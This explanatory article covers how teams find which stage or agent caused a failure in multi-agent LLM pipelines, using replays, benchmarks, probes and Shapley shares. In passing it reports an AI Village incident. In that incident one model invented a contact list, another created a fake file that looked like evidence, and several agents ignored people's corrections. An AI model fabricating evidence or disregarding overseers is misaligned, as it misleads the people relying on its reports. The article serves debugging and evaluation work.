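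One run passed all these checks under both methods. Liu and Lu then had a short program log out of an app in each restored version and try to reuse the run's first login token. One version accepted the token and the other rejected it. The two methods had created different tokens during the replay, and none of the checks had covered them.

### What the log must hold for a replay

Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs for DoVer, because agent messages alone don't contain enough to restore a run. The full record of stage 2 comes closer, since it has the inputs, outputs, versions and settings. Replaying the lisinopril visit would require several more items:

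| Item | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The program code of every later stage | Stages 3 and 4 must process the corrected dose as they would have at the time |
| The chart as stage 4 read it | The chart has changed since the visit |
| Clock readings and other values the code looked up itself | They would be different today |
| The exact order of all calls | Each recorded reply must go to the right call |
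| The random seed and the position in the sequence | Random choices may otherwise differ |
| A list of steps that changed outside data | The team must redo or restore those changes in a copy |

The chart is easy to overlook. The doctor signed the 20 mg entry, so the real chart probably shows 20 mg by the time the pharmacist asks about it. If stage 4 read that chart during a replay, the draft would match it, and no control replay could succeed by catching the mismatch. Stage 4 would then look worse at its job than it was.

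Replay software can detect some gaps in the log. SymTrace compares each request with the recorded one and stops at the first mismatch. Chawla and Koul's software stops if the pipeline makes more or fewer calls of a recorded kind than before, but it can miss a swap in the order of two calls.

### Hosted models and live services

Many pipelines use models hosted by a provider that can update or withdraw them. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, warns that rerunning a prompt next month "is a new experiment". Luan and colleagues, for example, had no confirmed record of which model version ran under the name they had requested.

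An unchanged model may also give different replies to the same request. Shah notes that a hosted model's replies can vary even at temperature 0, partly because the calculation depends on how many requests the server processes together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model at temperature 1.0, and none of the four repeated calls reproduced the earlier reply. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls did.

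In a pipeline with hosted models, the investigator usually can't repeat a run exactly and has to compare success rates instead. Alternating corrected and control replays is best, so that any change by the provider affects both. The control replays also show whether the failure still exists. If 19 of 20 control replays now produced the right dose, a later stage would probably have changed since the visit, and the investigator would learn little from the test about the original failure.

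Live services cause similar problems. In one of Luan and colleagues' tests, Wikipedia returned the requested data in the original run but rejected the request during the replay because it had received too many. Using the recorded reply would avoid this, but only if the replay makes the same request. After a correction, an agent may look up something new, for which the log has no reply.

### Replays must not reach real patients

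If stage 4 were connected to the real chart, the 20 control replays could enter the wrong dose 18 more times, and a link to a pharmacy could turn those entries into prescriptions. Chawla and Koul recommend running destructive tools in a sandbox, an environment where they can't affect anything outside it. For the scribe, the replays would write to a copy of the chart, which contains real patient data and needs the same protection as the original.

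Using recorded replies for such actions is safe but not always enough. As Luan and colleagues point out, returning a stored success message does not recreate the object that the original action made. If a later stage looks for a new medication entry, for example, that entry has to exist in the copy.

The team also has to reset the copy before every replay, or the dose entered in the first replay will still be there in the second. *VERSE* (2026), a study of methods for improving agents, starts each replay in a fresh copy of the software environment and counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. Requiring a second success takes little extra work, but it is a weaker check than a set of control replays. If a pipeline succeeds half the time anyway, it will succeed twice in a row by luck a quarter of the time.

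### The cost of replays

Replaying a short pipeline is cheap. At Hyperscribe's average of 26 cents per note, 40 complete runs would cost about $10, and replaying only the last two stages would cost less. Long agent runs cost far more to replay. Canale and Soulis ran 6,258 continuations, and their whole study, including development, used 66,074 model calls and 822 million input tokens.

Building the ability to replay a run can be a bigger obstacle than paying for the replays. Ma and colleagues had to add checkpoints and restarts to an agent framework that lacked them, and they describe the effort as considerable even for systems whose code they could change. Replay may also add little if the log is already good, as it was in Chen and colleagues' tests. For a scribe, it seems sensible to build a replay tool once, with a copy of the chart, and to use it on failures that recur or could harm a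 patient.

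## How well models find the fault by reading the log

In the lisinopril case, the investigator read four short records and formed a suspicion that a replay could test. Few teams can read hundreds of long agent logs that closely, so researchers have tried using language models to do it.

The model receives the log of a failed run, usually with the original task, and has to name the agent at fault and the step where the decisive mistake happened. Researchers use three methods. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and gives one answer. In the step-by-step method, researchers reveal the log one step at a time, and the model decides whether each new step is the mistake. In binary search, the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

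Agent accuracy is the share of logs for which the model names the agent at fault. Step accuracy is the share for which it names the exact step at fault, which is harder. If a web-browsing agent was at fault and took 12 of the 30 steps in a run, a model that picks any of those 12 has the right agent, but only one of them is the right step.

In May 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced the task of finding the fault from a log, along with Who&When, a dataset of logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Their best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% in identifying the step.

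The choice of method affects which of the two a model gets right. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, ran all three methods on the 184 Who&When logs with a newer model, GLM-5.2:

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |

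Given the whole log, the model was best at naming the agent and worst at naming the exact step. It missed by exactly one step in about 29% of the logs, more often than it named the right step. It may have miscounted the steps or blamed an instruction for a mistake in the action that followed. A person who checks the neighboring steps would recover many of these cases. The last column is less impressive than it looks because many of the logs have only about nine steps. In a nine-step log, a guess of the middle step is within three steps of the fault unless the fault is in the first or last step.

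### Frontier models on Who&When

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on part of the same benchmark. They kept the algorithm-generated logs, which average 9 steps, separate from the hand-crafted logs, which average 29.

| Model | Agent, algorithm-generated | Step, algorithm-generated | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted |
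|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

These step scores are far above 14.2%, but the samples are small. The percentages are consistent with 63 algorithm-generated logs and 28 hand-crafted ones, so Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 in the last column by one log, 11 to 10. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5's 35.7% is about 21% to 54%.

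Opus 5 found the right agent in 23 of the 28 hand-crafted logs. In 10 of those 23 it also found the right step, and in the other 13 it picked the wrong one. Some of those 13 answers may be defensible, since experts often disagree about which step was decisive.

### Do small models recognize more than they report?

Zheng and colleagues also tested seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters), which did much worse. They wanted to know whether these models fail to recognize the faulty step or recognize it but still give the wrong answer.

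As a model reads a log, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word fragment. The researchers trained a linear probe on the activations from the end of each step, using logs where the faulty step was known. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. They then used the probe to score every step in other logs and took the highest-scoring step as its answer.

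They then tried to get the models to use this information with a technique they call grafting. Grafting works on attention heads, which determine what earlier text a model draws on at each point. In the training logs, some heads gave most of their attention to the labeled faulty step, and others had the most influence on which step number the model wrote. For a new log, the software takes a vote among the first group of heads to pick a step, then adds a signal for that step to the second group. The model then writes its answer as usual.

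The ranges below show step accuracy across the seven models. The second column uses each model's best result from three prompting methods.

| Logs | Best prompt | Linear probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-generated | 11–24% | 37–48% | 22–38% |
| Hand-crafted | 4–18% | 18–29% | 11–29% |

Grafting beat the best prompt for every model in both groups. Zheng and colleagues call the difference between probe and prompt a "knows-but-won't-say gap". That name may be too strong, because the probe learned from labeled logs and the prompted models did not, so the probe could have picked up wording that tends to accompany the labeled steps. The experiment shows that the activations contain information that helps predict the label, but not that the model had worked out what went wrong.

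Grafting also requires access to a model's internals, which providers of hosted models usually don't offer. A team that can send its logs to a frontier model gets similar or better accuracy from an ordinary prompt. The study did not test grafting on a frontier model, where it might help more or not at all.

### Planting the error instead of judging it

Expert labels are slow to produce and open to dispute. *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark from July 2026, uses planted errors instead. Its pipeline exactly replays a successful run up to a chosen step, injects a mistake there and lets the run continue to failure, so the faulty step is known in advance. The benchmark has 12,326 failed runs from 26 sets of tasks involving text, images or video.

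Two research groups measured the basic methods on its text runs. Their figures for step accuracy disagree sharply for one of the methods.

| Measured by | Models | All at once | Step by step | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, 300 runs | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max | 68–72% | 66–72% | 64–70% |
| *ReCast*, 1,251 runs | Qwen3.5-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna | 21–33% | 60–64% | – |

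The models differ, but if weaker models were the only cause, the step-by-step results would probably be lower than they are. The prompts or the step numbering may explain the rest of the difference. In the all-at-once method the model has to give a step number, so a consistent counting error would ruin its score even if it found the mistakes.

Deng and colleagues' three models got only 15% to 38% of steps right on Who&When with the same three methods. Scores are higher on Who&When Pro partly because its text runs average only about six records each, so even a random guess is often right.

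The models were much worse at naming the kind of mistake, such as a hallucination or a wrong tool parameter. With the basic methods, Deng and colleagues' models chose the right category in 24% to 28% of runs. If a team uses a model to sort its failures by type, many will probably end up in the wrong group.

### Guessing the label without checking the run

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that much simpler programs could also score high on planted errors. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model checked the faulty step against the rest of the run.

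Their clearest example is ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games and accounts for 311 of the benchmark's runs. A rule that always picks the last step with any written reasoning finds the labeled step in 310 of them (99.7%). In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although it noted at an earlier step that the book wasn't where it looked. Recognizing that mistake from the text seems to require connecting the two steps, but the rule only checks whether each step contains reasoning. The rule works because the pipeline plants an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then resuming the run, and in ALFAgent the resumed steps contain no reasoning.

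Xu and Gao also trained a classifier that scores each step using only the words in that step. It found the labeled step in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents, where the reasoning nearly always continues to the end. Some of the words that counted most for ALFAgent were "already", "so" and "now". The classifier may succeed because the planted steps contain traces of the instruction that produced them, or because they state the mistake so plainly that a careful reader could spot it from that step alone. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

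In ALFAgent, the steps after an error are empty, but general-purpose models did not use the point where the reasoning stops to locate the error. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found between 56% and 59% of the errors. When the researchers filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 9.0.

Models that Xu and Gao had trained further on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7% to 100% on the original runs but lost between 31 and 99 points on the altered ones. One of them, Qwen3-8B, had lost only 4.5 points before this training. A company that bought such a model because of its benchmark score could find that it fails on the company's own logs.

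Planted errors can also change which method looks best. AFTraj, another benchmark, mixes 108 planted failures with 55 that agents produced on their own. A classifier that reads one turn at a time and GPT-4.1 both got 50.3% overall:

| Method | Planted failures | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

A team debugging a live product has only natural failures, so the second column is the relevant one. Task type confounds the comparison, because all the coding failures in AFTraj were planted and most of the natural failures come from other kinds of task. Among the 68 failures in the category with the most natural failures, the classifier's advantage on planted errors shrank to 12.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

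### Drawing the dependencies before judging

Deng and colleagues' own method, DeFA, works out how the steps of a run are connected before a language model decides which one was at fault. It first links each request to its result and each instruction to the action that carried it out. The model then marks where later steps used earlier content, flags steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and traces where each problem came from and whether a later step corrected it. Finally, the model compares the suspected steps and picks one.

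In one Who&When log, a web-browsing agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant compares two rankings at step 16, and the system outputs a count of five films at step 19, when the correct count is six. The links lead back from step 19 through step 16 to step 12, where the table is complete. The assistant had left *Demon Slayer* out of its comparison, so DeFA identifies step 16 as the fault, which matches the label. The same reasoning identifies stage 2 of the scribe as the fault.

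DeFA found the exact step in 49% to 53% of the Who&When logs, depending on the model, compared with 39% to 44% for the best of seven other methods. In Who&When Pro, it found the exact step in 76% to 80% of 300 runs. The links seem to matter, because accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues withheld them from the final judgment but kept the same suspects and evidence. Even with the map, DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of long runs (33 to 130 steps).

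Better models may make some of these more elaborate methods unnecessary. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, reported step accuracies of 52.0% on the algorithm-generated logs and 29.3% on the hand-crafted ones for an earlier graph-based method. GPT-5.6 Terra later got 52.4% and 35.7% from a prompt alone, although on fewer logs. *ReCast* reports lower accuracies for the graph-based method, 39.8% and 24.1%, with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

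### A classifier that takes milliseconds

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds the faulty record without a language model. It represents each record by its words and by short strings of characters, which capture pieces of tool names and error messages. It learns from labeled runs which of these features distinguish the faulty record from the others in the same run. It then scores every record in a new run and selects the one with the highest score. This takes about 9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

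| Test | Failures | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | Planted | 90.9% |
| Who&When logs used in *CatchBench* (2026) | Natural | 37.5% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 27.1% |

The drop from 90.9% is to be expected given the audit. Duan and colleagues also masked the content words in the Who&When Pro runs, and a version of the program without access to the task still found 86.8% of the faulty steps. That version couldn't see what the steps were about, so it is very unlikely to have been checking whether they were correct.

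The program also transferred poorly to unfamiliar systems. Duan and colleagues tested it on each of the eight agent frameworks in Who&When Pro after training it on the other seven. It found 49.0% of the errors, slightly fewer than the 49.4% it would have found by always guessing the last step. A team that wanted such a classifier would probably have to train it on labeled failures from its own pipeline.

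A count of words and characters scored 37.5% on the 126 logs in that test, which average about nine steps. The probes of small models scored 37% to 48% on algorithm-generated logs of about the same length. Much of what the probes found could therefore be wording too.

### What a team can delegate

A single answer from any of these methods is too unreliable to act on without a check, but a short list is considerably more reliable. In the *CatchBench* test, RecordRoute's top choice was right in 37.5% of logs, and its top three included the labeled step in 77.8%. Three random picks would have included it in 34.6%. For Captain-Agent's natural failures in TraceElephant, *ReCast*'s method ranked the labeled step first in 35.7% of logs and among the top five in 78.0%. The top-five result is less useful than it sounds because these logs are so short that five steps make up a large part of them.

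DeFA's list of suspected steps included the labeled step in 83.2% of the Who&When logs, but DeFA chose that step in only 52.7%. Some of these lists may be long, because DeFA adds every step that its links connect to a suspected step.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) divided the work in this way. Three language models marked the likely failure points in agent runs, some well over 100 steps long. Human annotators then read the same runs alongside the models' suggestions and made the final decision. Reviewers may accept a plausible suggestion too readily, so it is safer for them to look at some cases before seeing the models' suggestions.

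For the lisinopril visit, a useful answer from a model would look like this:

| Suspect | Evidence in the input | Evidence in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 | "now I take 10" | "lisinopril, currently 20 mg" |
| Stage 4 | The chart says 10 mg | 20 mg, with no warning |

A program can remove invented evidence by checking that the quoted words occur in the log. A pharmacist could then judge the two rows in about a minute. If the failure could harm other patients, the team can replay the visit with stage 2's output corrected. The reviewer should also be free to reject the whole list, because the labeled step was missing from roughly one list in five in the tests above.

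Teams should be careful about letting a model fill in an error table without review. Random mistakes could cancel out across cases, but a model that tends to attribute failures to the stage where they become visible would inflate that stage's count. Having a person check a random sample of cases from each row would reveal this bias.

### From agents to pipelines with few stages

These benchmarks use agent runs in which the same agent may act many times and the order of steps varies. A fixed pipeline should be easier in some respects. With four stages that each run once, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and identifying the component also identifies the step. Accuracy generally falls as logs get longer, so a short pipeline avoids the worst cases. Logging each step's full input also helps, since Chen and colleagues found that models locate more faulty steps when they can see it.

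AgentEval identified root causes with 72% accuracy, which is the closest evidence from company systems. The agents it examined still chose some of their own steps, so the figure is only a rough guide for a scribe.

Some faults in a scribe also don't show up in a text log. If stage 1 had transcribed "10" as "20", the transcript, the instruction and the dose field would all match, and a model reading them could at most notice that they differed from the chart. A person or a model that accepts audio would have to check the recording to find the error. It is probably better to review the log with a different model from the one that ran the stage, because a model may repeat its own mistake. If stage 2's model confuses old and current doses, for example, it may overlook that confusion when it reads the log.

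A team can measure how well a model finds faults in the team's pipeline by giving it logs of old failures whose cause is already known from human review or a replay. Planted errors are faster to collect, but the team should report results on them separately. It should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as always choosing the last stage.

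## Failures that several components cause together

Two defects caused the lisinopril failure, one in stage 2 and one in stage 4. Most methods for reading logs identify only one step, so even an answer that matches the expert label misses one of the defects.

Joint failures differ mainly in what happens when someone repairs only one part. This determines whether an ordinary replay can detect them.

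| Kind of failure | Example in the scribe | Effect of repairing one part |
|---|---|---|
| An error and a missed check | Stage 2 writes the old dose, and stage 4 doesn't compare it with the chart | Either repair usually gives the right dose |
| Two faults that each suffice | Stage 2 writes 20 mg, and stage 3 copies a sample entry for 20 mg from its own prompt | Neither repair helps |
| Acceptable outputs that conflict | The patient takes 5 mg twice a day. Stage 3 writes the daily total, 10 mg, and stage 4 reads it as the size of each dose | Either stage can adopt the other's meaning |
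| State shared across requests | A cache gives stage 4 another patient's medication list | Rerunning one visit by itself may not reproduce the failure |
| Later rounds that rewrite earlier ones | Round 3 records 10 mg, and round 9 changes it to 20 mg | A repair in an early round may not survive the later ones |

Many runs succeed without a check, so a missed check is not necessarily the cause of a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a finding from MAST, a list of 14 kinds of agent failure drawn from 150 runs, that verification failures were also frequent in successful runs. Before calling stage 4's failure to flag the problem a cause, the investigator should test whether a check would have saved this visit.

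Acceptable outputs often conflict because of something that nobody wrote down. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, gives an invented example. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate request that doesn't mention the departure city. The booking agent assumes that the traveler is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A form with a required field for the departure airport would have revealed the missing information. The report also recommends logging both each message and what the agent inferred from it. In the scribe, stage 4 would then record that it read "10 mg" as the size of each dose.

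### Shared state and repeated revision

A fault in shared state can begin in one request and cause harm in another. ChainSWE, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, measures this in coding agents that repair several bugs in one codebase. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct codebase, but only 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. By the benchmark's analysis, the inherited code caused 48% of the later failures.

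Shared files can also make an error look like evidence. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them that it wasn't real. The invented list might have done little damage without the file.

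A real case from Hyperscribe may be a failure that several components caused together. Shah and colleagues give "Cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)" as an example of a complex issue that needs extended research, which is one of the possible outcomes they list for an investigation. The trace of the affected visit might show another patient's data arriving but not how it got there. An investigator would need both patients' traces and the logs of every component that handled both visits, such as a cache, a queue or the code that manages recording sessions. Those logs would have to include each request's trace identifier. Replaying the affected visit alone might produce a clean note, because the other patient's data would no longer be in the shared component.

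Hyperscribe's revision of earlier rounds, which Shah and colleagues call "quadratic revision", also creates many possible paths for an error. A visit with 10 rounds has 45 pairs of an earlier and a later round (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and one with 20 rounds has 190. A diagnosis that comes up late in the visit can correct the description of earlier symptoms, but a late misunderstanding can also overwrite a correct entry. If the patient's husband mentions his own 20 mg dose in round 9, stage 2 might use it to change her entry from round 3.

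In that case, stage 2 made the first error in round 9, but the error did damage only because the pipeline let it replace a correct entry without comparing the evidence for the two doses. An investigator who replays the visit from round 3 also has to run every later round, and any of them may change the dose again.

### Several faults in one pile of complaints

Separate faults can be active at the same time without affecting the same request. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs reduced the quality of Anthropic's Claude models. InfoQ (2025) quotes the company's explanation that different symptoms on different platforms created a "confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

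According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), similar problems in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came from three unrelated product changes shipped between March and April 2026. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users' symptoms depended on when they used the product and which features they relied on.

Complaints that come from several separate faults may be easier to explain than a joint failure, because each bad response may have only one cause. The investigator can group the complaints by date, platform, version and feature, and look for a separate cause in each group. Searching for one cause of all the complaints would fail even with complete traces.

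### Dividing the effect between two fixes

For a failure within one visit, the investigator can extend the replay method to combinations of fixes. Suppose the second fix for the lisinopril visit is a check in stage 4 that compares the new dose with the chart and returns to the transcript if they differ. The invented results are:

| Fixes | Drafts with the right dose | Points above the control |
|---|---|---|
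| None (control) | 10% | 0 |
| Stage 2 corrected | 90% | 80 |
| Check added at stage 4 | 75% | 65 |
| Both | 95% | 85 |

One fix alone gains 80 points and the other alone gains 65, but applying both gains only 85. Adding the separate gains gives 145, which is 60 points too high because it double-counts the runs that either fix would have saved.

The Shapley value, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, removes the double counting. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that it was originally used to divide a profit fairly among producers who had earned it together. Here it divides the 85 points among the fixes. The investigator considers every order in which the team could apply the fixes, notes how many points each fix adds in each order, and averages those numbers for each fix.

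| Order | Added by correcting stage 2 | Added by the check at stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 first | 80 | 85 − 80 = 5 |
| Stage 4 first | 85 − 65 = 20 | 65 |
| Average | 50 | 35 |

Correcting stage 2 gets a share of 50 points and the check gets 35, for a total of 85. Either fix could gain 60 of these points, and whichever comes first gets credit for all 60. There is no reason to prefer one order, so averaging over both orders is necessary, and it gives each fix 30 points. Correcting stage 2 also gets the 20 points that only it can gain, and the check gets the 5 points unique to it.

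With 20 replays of each combination, each share would have a margin of error of about 14 points. That is too imprecise to establish that stage 2 has the larger share, because the difference comes from 18 successes with one fix and 15 with the other.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah tested the method on an artificial run that fails only if two specific steps both go wrong. Their joint effect was 0.91, so each step's exact share was 0.455. Sampling estimated the shares at 0.44 and 0.45, and at almost zero for a third, irrelevant step. Testing one step at a time gave effects that summed to more than the total, as in the lisinopril example. The test confirms that the calculation works when the causes are known, but not that it works on real agents.

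### When neither fix helps alone

Suppose stage 3's prompt also contains the sample entry for 20 mg. If the investigator corrects only stage 2, stage 3 still copies the sample, and if they remove only the sample, stage 3 copies the wrong dose from stage 2. Either fix alone gains 0 points, but both together gain 85.

If each fix were tested alone, neither stage would appear to be at fault. The Shapley calculation credits each fix with 42.5 points, the average of the 0 points it adds when applied first and the 85 it adds when applied second.

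Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, planted failures of this kind in a simulated payment system, where agents lost money because messages arrived late, out of order or not at all. The agents were fixed programs rather than language models, so every replay was exact. Sharma compared three ways of finding the harmful messages:

| Method | One fault | Two faults, harmful only together | Two faults that each suffice | Average replays per episode |
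|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair one message at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 8.4 |
| Find the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Shapley shares | 100% | 100% | 100% | 280.1 |

Sharma also studied 320 episodes in which message faults caused losses. In 27.8% of them, the effects of the individual repairs didn't add up to the total effect. In 5.6%, no individual repair had any effect, although the faults together caused a loss. These rates depend on how the simulator generates faults, so they don't show how common joint failures are in real systems.

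The smallest set of repairs is a good guide to what to fix and is easy to find, but it can leave out a contributing fault. In the original lisinopril case, correcting stage 2 would nearly always be enough, so the set would probably contain only that repair, even though the missing check also contributed.

Shapley shares can also mislead a team that is choosing a repair. Stage 2's share is 50 points, but correcting Stage 2 alone gains 80. Adding the check after that would gain only 5 more points on this visit. The check may still be worth building, because it could also catch wrong doses that come from a bad transcription.

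### What the shares depend on

The number of combinations doubles with each candidate fix. Four fixes have 16 combinations, including the control. Replaying each combination 20 times takes 320 runs, or about $83 at Hyperscribe's average cost per note. Ten fixes have 1,024 combinations and would cost more than $5,300, and an agent run with 20 suspected steps has over a million combinations. Shah's software therefore samples random orders within a fixed budget, which makes the shares less precise.

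The shares also depend on which fixes the investigator chooses. Suppose a better check at stage 4 gained 85 points alone and 85 in total when stage 2 was also corrected. Stage 2's share would fall to 40 and stage 4's would rise to 45, so stage 4 would now have the larger share even though nothing about the original visit had changed.

In the conflict over the meaning of "dose", both stages get a share of zero. The entry is right if stage 3 alone switches to writing the size of each dose, or if stage 4 alone switches to reading the number as a daily total. If both switch, they disagree again and the entry is wrong. Each fix therefore gains 100 points when it comes first and loses 100 when it comes second, which averages to zero. To repair this failure, the teams have to agree on a definition, which belongs to neither stage.

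A cause that the investigator leaves out gets a share of zero, and other components may be blamed for it. Sharma tested a method that could change only the agent's actions, not the messages it received. In one episode, a message confirming a payment went missing and another arrived out of order, and the merchant lost $28. The method attributed the loss to the agent's failure to ship the goods at the start, when the agent had no evidence that the customer had paid. Across all the planted message faults, the method attributed $114,383.40 of losses to the agents. A scribe team that tests only prompts could similarly blame a prompt for a fault in a database.

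*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (2025) raises a different objection, in the context of training agents. A failed run earns no reward, so its Shapley credits must sum to zero and give little guidance about who made the mistake. The paper looks for the earliest harmful message instead. This objection does not apply to the replay experiment, where the credits divide an improvement of 85 points.

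### Why a causal share is not a share of responsibility

Stage 4's 35 points are about 41% of the total, but this doesn't make whoever built stage 4 responsible for 41% of the harm. The replays would give the same 35 points whether the vendor had broken a promise to compare doses or nobody had asked for a comparison, though the difference would matter greatly in a contract dispute.

Moral responsibility depends on more than causation, and *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) lists intention and knowledge as further elements. It also warns that Shapley shares can assign more blame to those who contribute more to a task. For example, a stage that handles every drug in every visit has more chances to cause harm than one that rarely runs.

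*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) defines blame using what people believed about the effects of their actions and what they would have had to give up to act differently. In its main example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so each correctly believes that his own restraint would make no difference. They all overfish, and the fish die out. Each fisherman individually has almost no blame, although the group clearly caused the loss.

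Friedenberg and Halpern first assess how much the group is to blame, assigning more blame if its members could easily have coordinated. They then use the Shapley value to divide that blame among the members. The calculation is the same as for the two fixes, but it starts from a judgment about beliefs and costs instead of success rates in replays.

A similar problem arises when either of two faults would have caused the failure on its own. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment without knowing about each other. Both are morally and legally responsible, whichever bullet arrives first. By the same reasoning, a company could not excuse a dangerous prompt by showing that another company's error would have produced the wrong dose anyway.

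### Naming one step anyway

Some methods choose a single step even when several contributed. *DCFA* defines the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. In the lisinopril case, that error is in stage 2, because fixing it alone reduces the failure by 80 points, compared with 65 for the other fix. With only two fixes, this rule always selects the step with the larger Shapley share, because the shares differ by the same amount as the fixes' individual effects (15 points here). The rule can't identify a decisive error when neither fix helps alone.

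In DCFA, a language model writes a corrected version of the log and predicts the outcome, without actually running the corrections. For each step it considers, it corrects that step and all earlier ones together. If stages 2 and 3 both needed repair, the predicted failure would disappear only once the correction included stage 3, so the method might attribute the whole failure to stage 3. Other automatic methods also struggle when several faults combine. Such cases made up 41% of AgentEval's wrong attributions.

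Human experts also often choose different steps as the cause of a failure. MP-Bench, a benchmark that In and colleagues released in March 2026, contains 289 logs of failed runs from 121 configurations of multi-agent systems. Three experts, each with at least five years of experience in AI, independently read every log. They could mark any number of steps as causing the failure, and they explained what was wrong with each one and what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours.

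All three experts agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them had marked. Two experts marked another 27.8%, and a single expert marked the remaining 56.1%. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60%. Some of this came from the experts' different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expected the agents to start with a web search, while another thought it was acceptable to start by writing code.

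Two experts may mark different steps because both steps contributed to the failure or because one expert is wrong, so the disagreement doesn't prove that these failures had several causes. Only replaying the runs with the suggested corrections, separately and together, could distinguish these cases, but the experts based their labels only on reading.

In and colleagues argue that benchmarks that accept only one step as the correct answer understate how well models find faults, because they reject reasonable alternatives. MP-Bench instead ranks the steps by how many experts marked them as faulty and compares this ranking with the model's, where a perfect match scores 1.

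| Logs | Random ranking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Short, average 8 steps | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Long, average 33 steps | 0.13 | 0.44 |

The study blames the poor results in earlier work on the benchmarks rather than the models. Its criticism of the benchmarks is convincing, since a single label cannot be a fair standard when experts disagree so often, but ruling out the models goes too far. A ranking score gives partial credit, so it will usually be higher than a count of exact matches, and 0.44 on long logs still leaves much room for improvement. The study also didn't test whether repairing the top-ranked steps fixed more failures.

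When a team can't tell what caused a failure, the ranking is still more useful than a single label. Steps that every reader marks are good candidates to replay first. Combining models from different companies gave better rankings than asking one model three times, probably because they made different mistakes.

### Can better records solve the problem?

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why an investigator may fail to find the cause. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. They call the third case "diffuse causation" and attribute it to all the participants together. They write that the other two call for better record-keeping.

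This is right about incomplete records, although teams can't control some gaps, such as unrecorded changes to a hosted model. It is mostly wrong about steps that are hard to identify. Even with full records, the model in Chen and colleagues' tests found the right step in only 30% of failures, and the MP-Bench experts disagreed about how to interpret the same complete execution traces. Better records help, and replays can settle part of the disagreement. The rest depends on the definition, such as whether a missed correction counts, and more logging can't settle that.

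When no single correction prevents a failure, it can be hard to tell whether the investigator missed the decisive step or the failure needs several corrections. Testing corrections in pairs can reveal two faults that could each cause the failure alone, but this is impractical when hundreds of small actions contribute.

In Reid and colleagues' example of diffuse causation, several retailers each tell a price-setting agent to maximize profit. Each agent learns that its competitors match price cuts and often follow price rises, so prices settle above the competitive level even though the agents exchange no messages. Correcting one agent's latest price would change little. The report proposes remedies for the whole market, such as monitoring for matching price rises and suspending the agents involved.

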